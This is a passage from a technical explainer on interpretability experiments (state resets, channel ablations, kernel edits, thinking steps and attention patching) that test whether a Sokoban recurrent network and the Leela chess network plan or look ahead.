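This explanation doesn't apply to Sokoban, because the whole board is visible and its current layout alone determines the possible moves and their results. The only relevant information missing from the image is the number of moves already made, which matters because of the 120-move limit but probably affects few levels.

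The remaining state holds the results of earlier computation, which could be a plan or useful intermediate results, such as which squares are dead ends for a box. A stored state can also keep the network on one of two equally good routes. Without it, the keeper might set off one way, turn back and go the other way, even though the network would have looked equally far ahead each time. Even the intact network sometimes does this. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, and the keeper went right for three steps, returned to the start and went left.

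The start of a level hints at how a reset DRC would behave, because the network begins every level with a blank state. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded the first five moves of each level when they trained their probes, because the plan was still forming. A network reset at every move would be stuck in this early phase. It would be more informative to reset the network once, in the middle of a level, and then add thinking steps. If the solve rate recovered, the reset must have erased information that the network could recompute from the board.

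Some networks work out their plan from scratch at every move. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, which has no hidden state, and found that a probe could predict its future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5% (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms). The plan formed across the layers of a single pass and did not improve over successive moves. A DRC trained to carry its state forward has fewer layers per move and may rely on spreading the same work over several moves. By contrast, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) with resets, so its weights had adapted to them.

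### Corrupting the state midway

The most thorough tests of corruption come from networks that solve whole mazes and other puzzles at once. In 2021, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues showed that a recurrent network trained on small puzzles can solve somewhat larger ones if it runs for more iterations. Such networks often deteriorate when they run for too long, however, a problem that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call overthinking. They made two changes. One, which they call recall, supplies the puzzle again at every iteration. If φ_n is the state after n iterations, x the puzzle and r the repeated block, then

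without recall: φ_n = r(φ_{n−1}); with recall: φ_n = r(φ_{n−1}, x).

They also changed the training so that the network sometimes started from its own half-finished state and had to make progress from there. After training on 9×9 mazes, networks with both changes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average, and networks with recall alone solved 83%. Networks without recall failed at this size.

Bansal and colleagues then interfered with the state while the networks were running on 13×13 mazes:

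- They added random noise after one iteration. Networks with recall still solved the mazes, and networks without it did not.
- They set the whole state to zero after 50 iterations, when the network had already found the solution. Networks with recall rebuilt the solution.
- They replaced the state with one from 50 iterations on a different maze. Networks with recall returned to the maze in front of them. A network without recall has no access to the original maze after the swap, so it can only solve the other one.

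A network that recovers from a wiped or swapped state must have recomputed the answer from the input, because the state no longer held it. The network therefore doesn't need an unbroken chain of computation from the first iteration. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022) tests for this more generally by running a network on five different examples to get five different states, then continuing from each state on one new example and comparing the paths. Of the two networks compared, only the one that receives the input at every iteration is path independent.

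Recovery does not show whether the network normally uses its stored state. Two further experiments by Bansal and colleagues suggest that their networks do. When they moved the end of a solved maze two steps closer to the start, the networks corrected the solution in very few iterations. On a task where each output bit depends on all the input bits up to that point, they flipped one input bit after the network had finished. Recovery took longer when the flip affected more of the output. These results suggest that the networks repair an existing solution where they can instead of starting again.

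Recovery also doesn't show how a network computes its answer. In a maze without loops, for example, a network could repeatedly block any square with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the end, until only the route remained. It would recover from a wiped state without comparing routes. Taufeeque and colleagues cite Knutson and colleagues (2024), who argue that recurrent maze solvers of this kind generalise poorly and fail to implement correct algorithms. Bansal and colleagues also trained their best networks to continue from imperfect states, so the ability to recover may come partly from that training.

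Sesodia and colleagues obtained the opposite result with a network that does not receive its input again at each loop. They replaced part of the network's state with the same part from a run that started at a different node on the same cycle, then let the remaining loops finish. In two of three training runs, the network always gave the other run's answer when the state was copied after the second loop or later. In the third training run, this happened only from the sixth loop. The copied state thus held a partial result that the rest of the computation used. The support for a general hop-by-hop procedure is weaker, because when the copied state came from a different cycle, the network combined the two walks correctly in only one of five training runs.

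A DRC receives the encoded board at every tick, so it resembles Bansal and colleagues' networks with recall and might recover from a corrupted state. A small drop in its solve rate would then not show that the state held no plan, because the network could have rebuilt it. But a Sokoban network has to move while it recovers. If it pushes a box into a corner before it has rebuilt its plan, it loses the level, even though it could have found the solution a few ticks later. Bansal and colleagues' maze networks don't face this risk because the experimenters read the answer only at the end.

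### Adding thinking steps

Thinking steps are extra recurrent iterations given to a trained network, the reverse of an ablation. If cutting iterations harms a network because it has less time to plan, then adding them should help. A gain is also stronger evidence of planning than a loss, because general damage and unfamiliar activations would normally make a network worse.

Guez and colleagues got their gain of about 5% on medium Sokoban levels with up to ten thinking steps, and tested five networks on the same 5,000 levels. A fully connected LSTM, which does not store its state as a grid, did not improve, so recurrence alone doesn't guarantee that a network can use extra steps. But the LSTM also plays Sokoban much worse, and the comparison therefore cannot show that the grid state caused the difference.

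Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that six thinking steps raised its solve rate on medium levels by 4.7%, while performance declined slightly beyond 16 steps. Their network solved 76.6% of these levels after two billion training steps. If the gain is in percentage points, six thinking steps let the network solve about a fifth of the levels it would otherwise fail.

Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how the gain in solve rate from eight thinking steps, compared with none, changes during training. Most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. After that, it stayed steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the network learns when to take time on medium levels, so forced thinking helps less.

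The network seems to gain extra thinking time by sometimes walking the keeper in a circle without touching a box, which costs reward. Most of these cycles start in the first five moves of a level, and six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the network then followed the same path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. A DRC given no thinking steps can therefore still get thinking time from cycles, so the measured gain from adding steps probably understates how much the network benefits from extra computation.

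The plan also improved faster during cycles. The probe's F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 points for other moves made at the same stage of a level. Part of this difference may be because plans had more room to improve at the start of a cycle, when their F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% elsewhere.

Thinking steps helped most on levels whose shortest solutions are longer and on levels where the network would otherwise push its first box too early. Delaying that push does not fully explain the gain, since the network makes it after more than six moves on average even without forced thinking. DRC(1,1) also gained from thinking steps, but more steps did not help it solve levels with longer solutions.

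Extra steps don't always help, and can do harm. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level that the network solved with up to 16 thinking steps but not with 32 or more. They also replaced the output layers with simple probes so that the network could play on larger boards, and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every zigzag level up to 15×15 and failed at 16×16 and above, however many thinking steps it had. Extra steps should have helped if the network could extend a route indefinitely, so something else must limit it, perhaps how far the state can reliably carry a route.

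### Iterative refinement and search

If performance declines smoothly as an experimenter removes steps, the network probably improves its answer a little at each step. This is called iterative refinement, and search is only one form of it. A network could also refine its answer by extending a single route one square at a time, or by correcting a rough route where it runs into a wall, without comparing several plans as a search does.

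Tasks without choices show that a smooth curve is weak evidence of search. In Sesodia and colleagues' task, each loop brings the network closer to the answer even though there is only one path. In Bansal and colleagues' bit task, longer strings take more sequential work, but the network has no alternatives to weigh.

A smooth average can also hide sudden changes on individual problems. Suppose a tenth of the levels in a set need one step, a tenth need two, and so on up to ten. Removing one step at a time would lower the solve rate by ten points each time, even though each level would go straight from solved to unsolved. To find out whether the plan improves gradually, an experimenter has to track it on individual levels, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with their probe.

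A sudden collapse doesn't rule out step-by-step computation either. Sesodia and colleagues also trained an ordinary 32-layer transformer on their task, with a slower learning rate. On four-hop questions, a probe found no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers, but found all three intermediate nodes and the answer between layers 26 and 30. Cutting the last seven layers would remove all four at once, even though the network passes through the same nodes as the looped one.

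There would be better evidence for search if, among levels with equally long solutions, the network needed more steps on those with more alternatives to consider. Taufeeque and colleagues compared their DRC with A*, a search algorithm that first explores the positions it estimates to be on the shortest solutions. The number of positions A* explored on a level did not predict how many thinking steps the DRC needed. This is evidence against a search like A*, but a network that judged positions differently would explore different ones.

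They also looked for the parts of a search. In one level, the network's plan for a box changed from one route to another, but they found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared their values. This suggests that the network revises a single plan, though they do not rule out a search that their probes missed.

*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a looped transformer whose behaviour looks more like trial and error. A learned connection controls how much of each loop's output to keep. It mostly discards the outputs until one completes the solution, keeps that one, and then leaves the state unchanged. Truncating such a network would probably make performance on each puzzle drop abruptly once the cut removes the loop that completes the solution. A separate test would be needed to tell whether the discarded outputs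 are candidate solutions that the network compares or unfinished versions of one solution.

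## Removing plan-carrying channels in a Sokoban network

Resetting a DRC's whole state erases everything it has carried over from earlier moves, including anything unrelated to future moves. A more selective test is to erase only the channels that seem to hold a plan and compare the damage with that from erasing other channels. In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues did this with the DRC(3,3) from the 2024 work on Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues published the study in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

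### What a path channel encodes

Each of the network's three layers passes on 32 channels, 96 in total. The researchers inspected every channel while the network played, guessed what it responds to, and tested the guesses on other levels and by editing the channels. They sorted the channels into seven groups.

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation on a square marks | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
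| Box movement | 20 | a box will leave this square in one particular direction | path |
| Agent movement | 10 | the keeper will leave this square in one particular direction | path |
| Combined path | 29 | a mixture of two or more directions | path |
| Grid next action | 4 | the keeper's next move, on the keeper's own square | non-path |
| Pooled next action | 4 | the keeper's next move, on every square | non-path |
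| Entity | 8 | mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the keeper | non-path |
| No label | 21 | unclear | non-path |

The 59 path channels hold routes. A route is a line of neighbouring squares, each with an active channel that points to the next square. In the small level from the first section, each box needs one push to the right, so a complete plan would include a box-right activation on each box's square.

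A plan can use the same square twice. In that level, the keeper moves right from the middle square of the top row on its third move and left from it on its eleventh, and storing one direction per square could not represent both moves. The network has short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels, which cover roughly ten to fifty moves ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, while the short-term channel for the first push suppresses the short-term channel for the second. After the first push, the suppression ends and the second push appears in its short-term channel.

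Together, the movement channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%. When a square where the move will happen is paired with one where it will not, the first has the higher activation more than 95% of the time.

Some of the 37 non-path channels may also hold pieces of the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues fitted a linear regression to each channel's activations, first with only what is visible on the board, then with the network's future moves as well. Adding the future moves raised the correlation with the real activations from 21% to 66% for box-movement channels and from 23% to 48% for combined ones, but also from 16% to 40% for the unlabelled channels. Their informal note on one unlabelled channel reads "some box-left-moves?".

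### Erasing what a channel has stored

The simplest way to erase a channel's past is to set it to zero, but this could feed later layers a value they rarely met in training. Taufeeque and colleagues instead used what they call a single-step cache ablation. Let F stand for one whole step of the network, so that normally s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the current board. To erase the past of a group of channels G, they first ran the network on the previous board from a blank state:

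r = F(0, x_{t−1}).

They then took the channels in G from r and all the other channels from the real state s_{t−1}. The network computed its next step from this mixed state and the current board.

By the twentieth move, a path channel normally holds the result of 19 steps of computation. After the replacement, it holds only what the network can compute from the nineteenth board in one step, so the ablation removes anything carried over from earlier steps. The entity channels should lose little because the targets are visible on every board, and so should the next-action channels because the network recomputes the next move at every step.

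This procedure limits distribution shift. Every level starts from a blank state, so the later layers received values like r in training, on the second move of each level. A cruder ablation had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced the entire hidden state with its average at the first tick of every step, the network solved no levels. That ablation also affected all 96 channels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the replacement values.

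Some distribution shift remains, however, because a mixed state combines a newly started plan in some channels with 19 steps of accumulated results in the others, a combination that did not occur in training. The ablation also leaves some planning intact, since the network can still extend a route through nine layers on the previous board and nine more on the current one. It therefore tests whether the network needs a plan built up over many moves, and a network that planned from scratch at every move could perform just as well under the ablation.

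### How much the network loses

The researchers ran the ablation on medium levels and reported each drop in solve rate as a share of the original solve rate, not in percentage points. The caption of their results table calls the results a percentage drop "compared to the original network", and they describe a network that solves no levels as having a drop of 100%, although the intact network solves only 76.6% of medium levels. The last column below converts the drops into solve rates, assuming the same 76.6% baseline.

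| Channels replaced | Number | Relative drop in solve rate | Levels still solved (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 76.6% |
| All non-path channels | 37 | 10.5% ± 1.9% | 69% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% ± 2.4% | 45% |
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% ± 2.8% | 32% |

The fair comparison is between 37 path channels and all 37 non-path channels, since replacing more channels could do more damage regardless of what they hold. Replacing the path channels still does about four times as much damage (41.3/10.5 ≈ 3.9). At the extremes of the error margins, the ratio ranges from about 3 to 5.

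Removing the other 22 path channels adds only 16.3 points to the relative drop, so most of the drop comes from removing the first 37. Path channels seem to do partly separate jobs, since the 22 left intact when only 37 were removed should have protected the network better if all the channels were interchangeable. This fits their division into directions, layers and time horizons. A different random draw of 37 might cause a larger or smaller drop, depending on which directions it left intact.

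The two groups have the same number of channels, but the replacement changes their activations by different amounts. A non-path channel that can be recomputed from one board barely changes, while a path channel may lose a long route and change a lot. This difference is acceptable in a test of memory, since a small change in the non-path channels means that they held little information from earlier steps. But it makes the non-path channels a weak control for general damage. Path channels feed into the next-action channels, so a large disturbance to them could cause bad moves even if the network did not need the particular route they held. A stricter control would disturb both groups by the same amount, or match channels by how much their activations vary over a level.

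The medium set contains only levels that a weaker DRC failed to solve, so erasing stored routes probably hurts performance more there than on unfiltered levels.

The 10.5% drop has several possible causes. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the non-path channels mostly hold short-term information, along with some state that helps the network choose between moves, and that the network uses the unlabelled ones more on difficult levels. The regression suggests that those channels may also hold parts of the plan. Some of the drop may also come from the mismatch between new and old channels, in which case replacing any channels would lower the solve rate. Replacing only the 16 clearly labelled non-path channels would help separate these causes. If the solve rate didn't change, the unlabelled channels would probably explain the loss.

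Reasonable play on these levels does not require memory. A ResNet, which carries nothing between moves, solved 59.4% of medium levels in the same study. The DRC without its stored routes solves about 32%, close to the 28.1% of a trained DRC(1,1). The DRC(3,3) therefore relies on its path channels much more than the task requires. Since the current board contains almost all the information in earlier boards, the network mostly loses earlier computation. One possible exception is a combined path channel that, according to the researchers' notes, may track elapsed time on one square.

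### Writing a different plan into the state

If path channels store the plan that the network follows, writing a different plan into them should change its moves. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on 10,000 moves. They edited a group of channels according to their labels to cause a different move from the one the network was about to make. This succeeded in 86.3% of cases for box-movement channels and 53.2% for agent-movement channels. They attribute the lower figure to cases where the keeper was pushing a box, when the agent-movement channels do not affect the move.

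The next-action channels scored highest, at 98.9% for the grid group and 99.7% for the pooled group. These channels only pass the chosen move on to the output layers, so a high score shows that a channel influences the next move, not that it stores a plan. The cache ablation provides evidence that the path channels do store a plan, because replacing their older contents does much more damage.

The scores are also generous, since they count a case as a success if any of the alternative moves can be induced. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the state of the same network with linear probes. Their box probe scored 82.5% under this rule, but only 49.3% when they averaged over the alternatives. For the keeper's movements, the scores were 20.7% and 7.1%. The 86.3% figure should therefore be compared with 82.5%, and it overstates how often an experimenter could impose a particular push.

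Some of the edits in the 2024 experiments failed. The network tended not to make a push that would immediately get a box stuck, even when the edited state called for it. Each edit also changed only the current square, so the rest of the state could still hold the old route. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. This ability to replan may be one reason the network still solves about a third of medium levels without its stored routes.

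Bush and colleagues wrote plans into a different DRC(3,3), which they had trained for 250 million steps, and measured the effect over whole levels. They used linear probes that read the 32 cell-state values on a square. One probe predicted how the keeper would next enter the square, and another how a box would next leave it. For each possible answer k, such as "up" or "never", the probe has a vector w_k. Adding it to the cell state g on a square,

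g′ = g + w_k,

pushes the network towards representing that answer.

The researchers built 25 levels in which the keeper could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 25 in which a box could take a short or a long route to a target. They rotated and reflected these to make 200 levels of each kind. At every step, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the first move of the long route until the network made that move. An intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

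The edits sent the keeper the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. The box edits succeeded in 56% of levels in the first layer, 73% in the second and 81% in the third. Random vectors scaled to a similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of keeper levels and 4% to 32% of box levels. Unlike the cache ablation, this control matches the size of the disturbance. However, the keeper results for random vectors varied by more than 30 points between the five draws, so some random vectors sent the keeper the long way quite often.

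The experimenters supplied only the first move of the long route and the network computed the rest, which suggests that it uses its stored routes to build further ones. But the "never" vectors may have acted like walls across the short route, in which case a network that found the shortest unblocked route at every move could also take the long one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the network uses these representations of future moves, but provides weaker evidence about how it computes them.

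### Cutting the connections between rival routes

The cache ablation and the edits give evidence about the routes the network stores. To find out how the network computes those routes, Taufeeque and colleagues examined its kernels, the small grids of weights through which one channel influences another.

Some kernels extend a route by one square in the direction of its channel, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Others start a turn by activating a channel for a different direction, but their weights are smaller, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it. Walls and targets add negative contributions that end the extension. Another set of kernels, with mostly negative weights, connects short-term box channels for different directions, so the strongest direction on a square suppresses the others. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

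Cutting those connections tests this account. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. In the intact network, both routes are active at first, but the slightly stronger one, which starts by going down, suppresses the other over the next two moves. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. In their slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they write that the network is then "not able to select the plan".

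General damage would not normally produce this result. It might weaken both routes or fill the state with noise, but here both routes survived and one specific step failed in the way expected from the weights. The test is narrow, though, because it used one purpose-built level and measured activations. It shows that these kernels make the two directions compete, but not how many more ordinary levels the network would fail to solve without that competition.

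The researchers tested backtracking on more levels. In one 20×20 level, a route that starts at the target runs into a wall. Negative activation at the wall then spreads back along the route and weakens it, so another branch can take over. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. They repeated the intervention on moves from 512 levels, at moments when part of a route lost more than half its activation in one step and the activation at a neighbouring square had been negative just before. Making that activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest the rate was lower for short-term channels because negative activation has other uses there, such as in the competition between directions.

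Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network fails on zigzag levels larger than 15×15 because its activations fade as a route gets longer. When they multiplied all the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25×25. This supports the idea that these kernels build the route, though strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well. Larger factors could trap the network in wrong routes.

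The competition between routes raises the question of whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it held several plans at once, but in the level with two equal routes it briefly holds both. They now describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, meaning a system produced by training that itself optimises for a goal, though its way of choosing between routes is crude. They started it in a state that already held two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long. When both were two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. It therefore seems to choose whichever route connects first and most strongly, which usually favours short routes, rather than comparing their lengths.

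The kernels also explain how the network finds a route for a single box better than how it chooses the order in which to push several. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network handles each box separately, and that they cannot yet explain when it switches between boxes. In the small level in the first section, finding a route for each box would not be enough, because pushing box A first blocks box B. The network often solves levels with such traps, perhaps using the heuristics that the researchers think the unlabelled channels support.

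### Results from other training runs

The cache ablation and the kernel interventions used one trained network. To check whether other networks have the same structure, Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random seeds. Instead of labelling channels by hand, they automatically labelled a channel as a movement channel if its AUC for predicting some future movement was above 95%. This gave 28 to 36 movement channels in each new network and 38 in the original. All five networks had short-term and long-term channels and similar extension kernels, and most had the winner-takes-all pattern.

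This makes it less likely that the path channels are an accident of one training run. But on the original network, the rule matched the manual labels for box and agent channels with an F1 score of only 73.7%. It also did not look for combined path channels, which make up 29 of the 59 channels in the cache ablation. The replication covers only the labels and the kernels. A cache ablation on the other four networks would show whether they also depend on their stored routes. All five networks have the same architecture and play the same game, and Taufeeque and colleagues note that a ResNet or a transformer may learn a different algorithm.

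## Removing attention links in a chess network

A Sokoban network can work on a route over many moves because its recurrent state stores the route. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela) has no such state, so any look-ahead has to happen within a single pass over the board. Some squares would have to hold information about future moves, and attention heads would have to carry it to the squares that determine the current move's score. An experimenter can interfere with either the stored information or its transfer.

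### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

To find positions in which Leela was likely to look ahead, Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 tactical puzzles on the chess site Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning move and a record of the best line of play for both sides. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The first move loses a knight if judged only by its immediate result.

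To remove puzzles that simple heuristics could solve, the researchers used a much weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- The weaker network gave none of the player's moves in the best line a probability above 10%.
- Leela gave every one of those moves a probability of at least 50%.
- The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line was close to forced.

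About 22,500 puzzles passed the filter, or 2.5% of the original set. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as the weaker network, so it might solve some of these puzzles by recognising patterns that the weaker network is too small to store. Leela is more likely to be using look-ahead on the filtered puzzles, but the filter cannot distinguish look-ahead from a larger stock of heuristics.

### Patching one square

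Jenner and colleagues then used activation patching with replacement activations from slightly altered boards. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a board only if it lowered Leela's probability for the original best move to below 10% and lowered the weaker network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. They also discarded boards that clearly improved the player's position, since these often just introduced a better move. From the rest, they chose the board that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least.

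The altered board thus differs from the original in a detail that affects Leela but has little effect on the weaker network. The researchers ran Leela on the original board, replaced the activation of one square in one layer with its value from the altered board, and then computed the remaining layers.

The square with the largest effect changes with depth. In early layers it is the altered square, because the two inputs differ only there. In late layers it is the square where the first move lands, because Leela computes the move's score partly from that square. These two results are expected, but in the middle layers the square where the third move lands becomes important. In the knight puzzle, the largest effect moves from the altered square h6 to h4, where the rook will give checkmate, and then to g6.

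Patching the third move's square in layer 10 causes the average loss of 1.88 log odds mentioned in the first section. As a control, the researchers set aside the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, then took the largest loss among the other 61 squares on each puzzle. That loss averaged 0.55. The control is demanding because it compares one square chosen in advance with the most damaging of 61.

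The landing square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect, even when it differs from the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or erasing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

### Cutting one attention entry

If information about the third move sits on its landing square, something has to move it to the first move's landing square. The researchers patched the output of one attention head at a time and found that L12H12 (layer 12, head 12) had a much larger average effect than any other. For a square i, a head's output is a weighted sum over all squares j,

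o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j,

where v_j is what the head reads from square j and A_ij is the attention entry. Let t₁ and t₃ be the landing squares of the first and third moves. In 29.8% of puzzles, the entry from t₃ to t₁ is the largest of the head's 4,096 entries. In the knight puzzle, this entry would carry information from h4 to g6.

Jenner and colleagues set only this entry to zero. In over 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. General damage to the network is a poor explanation, since the larger intervention should have caused more of it.

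The entry matters less in most of the other puzzles, either because Leela does not need the information there or because the information also travels by other paths. The experiment therefore identifies one link that some solutions depend on, but it cannot measure how often Leela looks ahead.

### Blocking the consequences of a move

An algorithm that looks ahead also has to work out what a future move would achieve. Many of Leela's attention heads follow the way a particular piece moves. A "knight head", for example, mostly connects squares a knight's move apart. By inspecting attention patterns, Jenner and colleagues found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360. They guessed that if the third move puts a rook on a square, the rook heads help compute what a rook there would attack.

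To test this, they zeroed every entry that carries information out of the third move's landing square, but only in heads for the type of piece that makes the move. They kept the entry between the move's starting and landing squares so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, so that there were consequences left to compute. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Doing the same in heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

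Of the chess ablations, this one comes closest to testing look-ahead as defined, because it targets the effects of a future move while leaving the move itself intact. The two controls also rule out the simplest kinds of general damage as explanations. However, a network that had memorised patterns spanning several moves would need much of the same information. To recognise "knight sacrifice, pawn takes, rook mates on the open line" as a single pattern, it would have to check which squares a rook on h4 would attack, so the intervention would disrupt pattern recognition as well as calculation.

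Tests on positions with unusual arrangements of pieces could distinguish memorised patterns from a general procedure, because memorised patterns should fail sooner. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, which extends these experiments, leaves the question open and proposes tests on positions absent from the training data or on chess with slightly different rules.

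### Where the effects weaken

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and the way they filtered their puzzles limits the claim further. They removed puzzles that Leela fails, because they could not know which line it was following in those. The filtered set also contains far more sacrifices than usual. The first and second moves land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, mostly because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

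On the remaining 17%, roughly 3,800 puzzles, the effects are generally much weaker. Most keep the same pattern, but for L12H12, cutting the other 4,095 entries does more damage than cutting the single entry between the third and first moves' squares. The researchers suggest that the head may have a different function in these positions. Cutting the entry from the third move's square to the second move's square had an even smaller effect.

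The single-entry result is therefore strongest for sacrifices that the opponent accepts. It still shows that a network that chooses its move in a single pass can learn to depend on information about a later move. But if cutting the same entry in a random middlegame position changed nothing, that would reveal little about whether Leela was looking ahead.

### Longer lines and other heads

Diogo Cruz studied this variation between positions in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz labelled each puzzle by the squares on which its moves land, numbering the squares in order of first appearance. The knight puzzle is a 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. In a 123 puzzle, all three landing squares differ. Besides the puzzles from the original study, Cruz used about 2,200 puzzles with lines of seven moves. Cruz gives the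 original filter's thresholds as 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply, slightly different from those Jenner and colleagues give.

The effects of patching whole heads on the three-move puzzles depended heavily on the type of puzzle. On type 112 puzzles, L12H12 had the largest effect of any head, 0.73 log odds, but it mattered less on the other types. On type 111, L11H10 and L11H13 had the largest effects. On types 122 and 123, no head stood out.

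For longer lines, Cruz patched the landing squares of the fifth and seventh moves. The size of the effect seemed to depend on how the last three moves relate to each other.

| Last three landing squares | Examples | Effect of patching the final move's square |
|---|---|---|
| The first two are the same, the third differs | 112, 11223 | strong |
| All three differ | 123, 11234 | moderate |
| The last two are the same, the first differs | 122, 11233 | weak |

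The same ordering held for the third and fifth moves and, less clearly, for the seventh. Cruz concluded that Leela uses similar mechanisms at different distances into the future. L12H12 fits this conclusion, since in 11223 puzzles it carries information from the fifth move's square directly to the first move's square. But Cruz used the same puzzles to find the ordering and to support it, and some puzzle types, such as 12334, do not fit. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of how far ahead Leela represents moves. Patching its square has a small effect, and a probe finds the square only slightly more accurately in Leela than in an untrained network.

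Other heads carry some of the look-ahead information in other positions. L12H17 mostly carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square in five-move puzzles and has little effect in three-move ones. It matters more when the line does not end in checkmate, whereas L12H12 matters more when it does. L13H3 plays a similar but smaller part. An experimenter who tested only L12H12 on puzzles without checkmates could therefore miss the relevant link and conclude that Leela hardly looks ahead.

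Cruz also tested whether Leela compares alternative lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test required puzzles with two candidate first moves, each with a probability of at least 30% and a clear continuation. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the log odds of the first move in the other line, which Cruz takes as evidence that the network considers several lines.

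The evidence that Leela compares lines inside the network is limited. Its move probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one candidate's score automatically raises the other's probability. L12H12 also seemed to carry information within each line without mixing the two. The results therefore fit a network that evaluates two lines in parallel and compares them only when it turns scores into probabilities. Whether that counts as search depends on how much comparison the definition requires. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles for each type reported.

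### Solutions that disappear before the output

Both studies concentrated on puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues instead examined failures, using a form of test-time ablation. To see which move Leela favours after a given layer, they set the outputs of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling steps between layers, and read the move probabilities from the result. This way they found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", whose solution appears in a middle layer but is gone from the output. They filtered the puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did, and also required Leela to find the player's later moves once the first had been played.

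In 87.3% of these puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice. Leela's final choice is usually a quiet move. Almost half of the lines end in checkmate, and about half of those mates come on the player's second move.

The look-ahead tests gave similar results here to those on solved puzzles. For example, cutting the L12H12 entry again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the probability of the winning move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

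Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the cut could change the intermediate solution. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the winning move was still the top choice after the second-last layer. They cut entries in L12H12 and read the move probabilities at that layer.

| Entries set to zero in L12H12 | Winning move loses top place | Log odds fall by more than 1 |
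|---|---|---|
| The one from the third move's square to the first move's square | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| All 4,095 others | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| The largest of the others | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last row adds a control that the original study lacked, and it shows that cutting just any heavily weighted entry does not have the same effect. The winning move often leads only narrowly at this layer, with a median probability of 39%, so even the controls sometimes displace it. The targeted cut displaces it in 29.9% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound because the information can also reach the first move's square by other paths.

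They attribute the wrong final answers to a preference for safe play in the late layers. To measure this preference, they used hand-written evaluation terms from the chess engine Stockfish, such as king safety and the opponent's threats. They estimated how activations would have to change for Leela to favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations after the second-last layer in the opposite direction. This steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

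On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones. But it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore solutions that Leela had already found. Bolder play probably helps on puzzles in general, because their solutions often involve sacrifices. The higher rate on forgotten puzzles still supports the claim that caution overrides a solution, though the 71.7% overstates how many puzzles steering solved by restoring an earlier solution.

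Leela's average estimate of the player's chance of winning is 21.6% in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. After the winning move, the estimate for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. So before the move, one part of the computation favours the winning move, but the overall assessment does not register a win. It would be more accurate to say that look-ahead has raised the score of the right move, but not by enough, than to say that Leela has solved the puzzle internally.

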